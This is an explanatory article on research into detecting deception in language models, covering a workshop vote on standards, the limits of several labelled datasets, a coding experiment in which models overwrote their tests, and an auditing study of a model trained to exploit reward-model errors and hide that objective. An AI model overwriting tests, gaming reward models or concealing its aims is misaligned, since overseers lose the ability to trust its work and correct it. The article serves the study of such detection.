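Researchers don't expect every new detector to pass this kind of test. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 25 researchers who voted on standards for studies of deception detection. Only two of 16 votes were for making it essential to document how a detector holds up when a model trains against it. Several participants considered this a major research question of its own. One suggested that a paper need only state whether it claims its detector is safe to train against.

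### Lies made to order

In all these experiments, the researchers could look up the truth. For the stories about profit targets, Roger and colleagues got it by asking GPT-4, and they acknowledge that asking a capable chatbot would solve at least some of their datasets. They used smaller models and didn't let the detectors ask one, to imitate a future system that knows things people can't check. They also used the true labels to decide which methods to present in the main part of the paper. A developer facing real tampering wouldn't have these labels to help choose a detector.

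The hard questions for the quirky models were hard only relative to the easy ones. A person can check any of the sums, so the results can't show that a probe would keep working on questions no person can answer. A single name also determined whether the models made mistakes, and a model that routinely misleads people may not separate truth from output as clearly.

Cundy and Gleave counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted information the assistant had been given. This definition made the labels reliable, but it excluded true statements that mislead, which did so much harm in the shopping experiments. Their labellers also followed a fixed rule, whereas real people notice some lies without help and doubt some honest answers.

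The cheating in the coding experiment is more realistic because it emerged in training without prompting. But the researchers could check whether a program had overwritten its tests, and most tasks people give language models have no such simple check.

A different exercise tested whether investigators can find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't want it. They gave it invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these errors and trained it to conceal its objective. It also exploited the other five, and new ones described in a prompt.

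Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine the model and its training data found the objective, but the team that could only send it questions did not. The successful teams all came across the invented documents, and Marks and colleagues say this may have made the task unrealistically easy. If a model picked up the same objective gradually from many ordinary human ratings, there would be no such documents to find.
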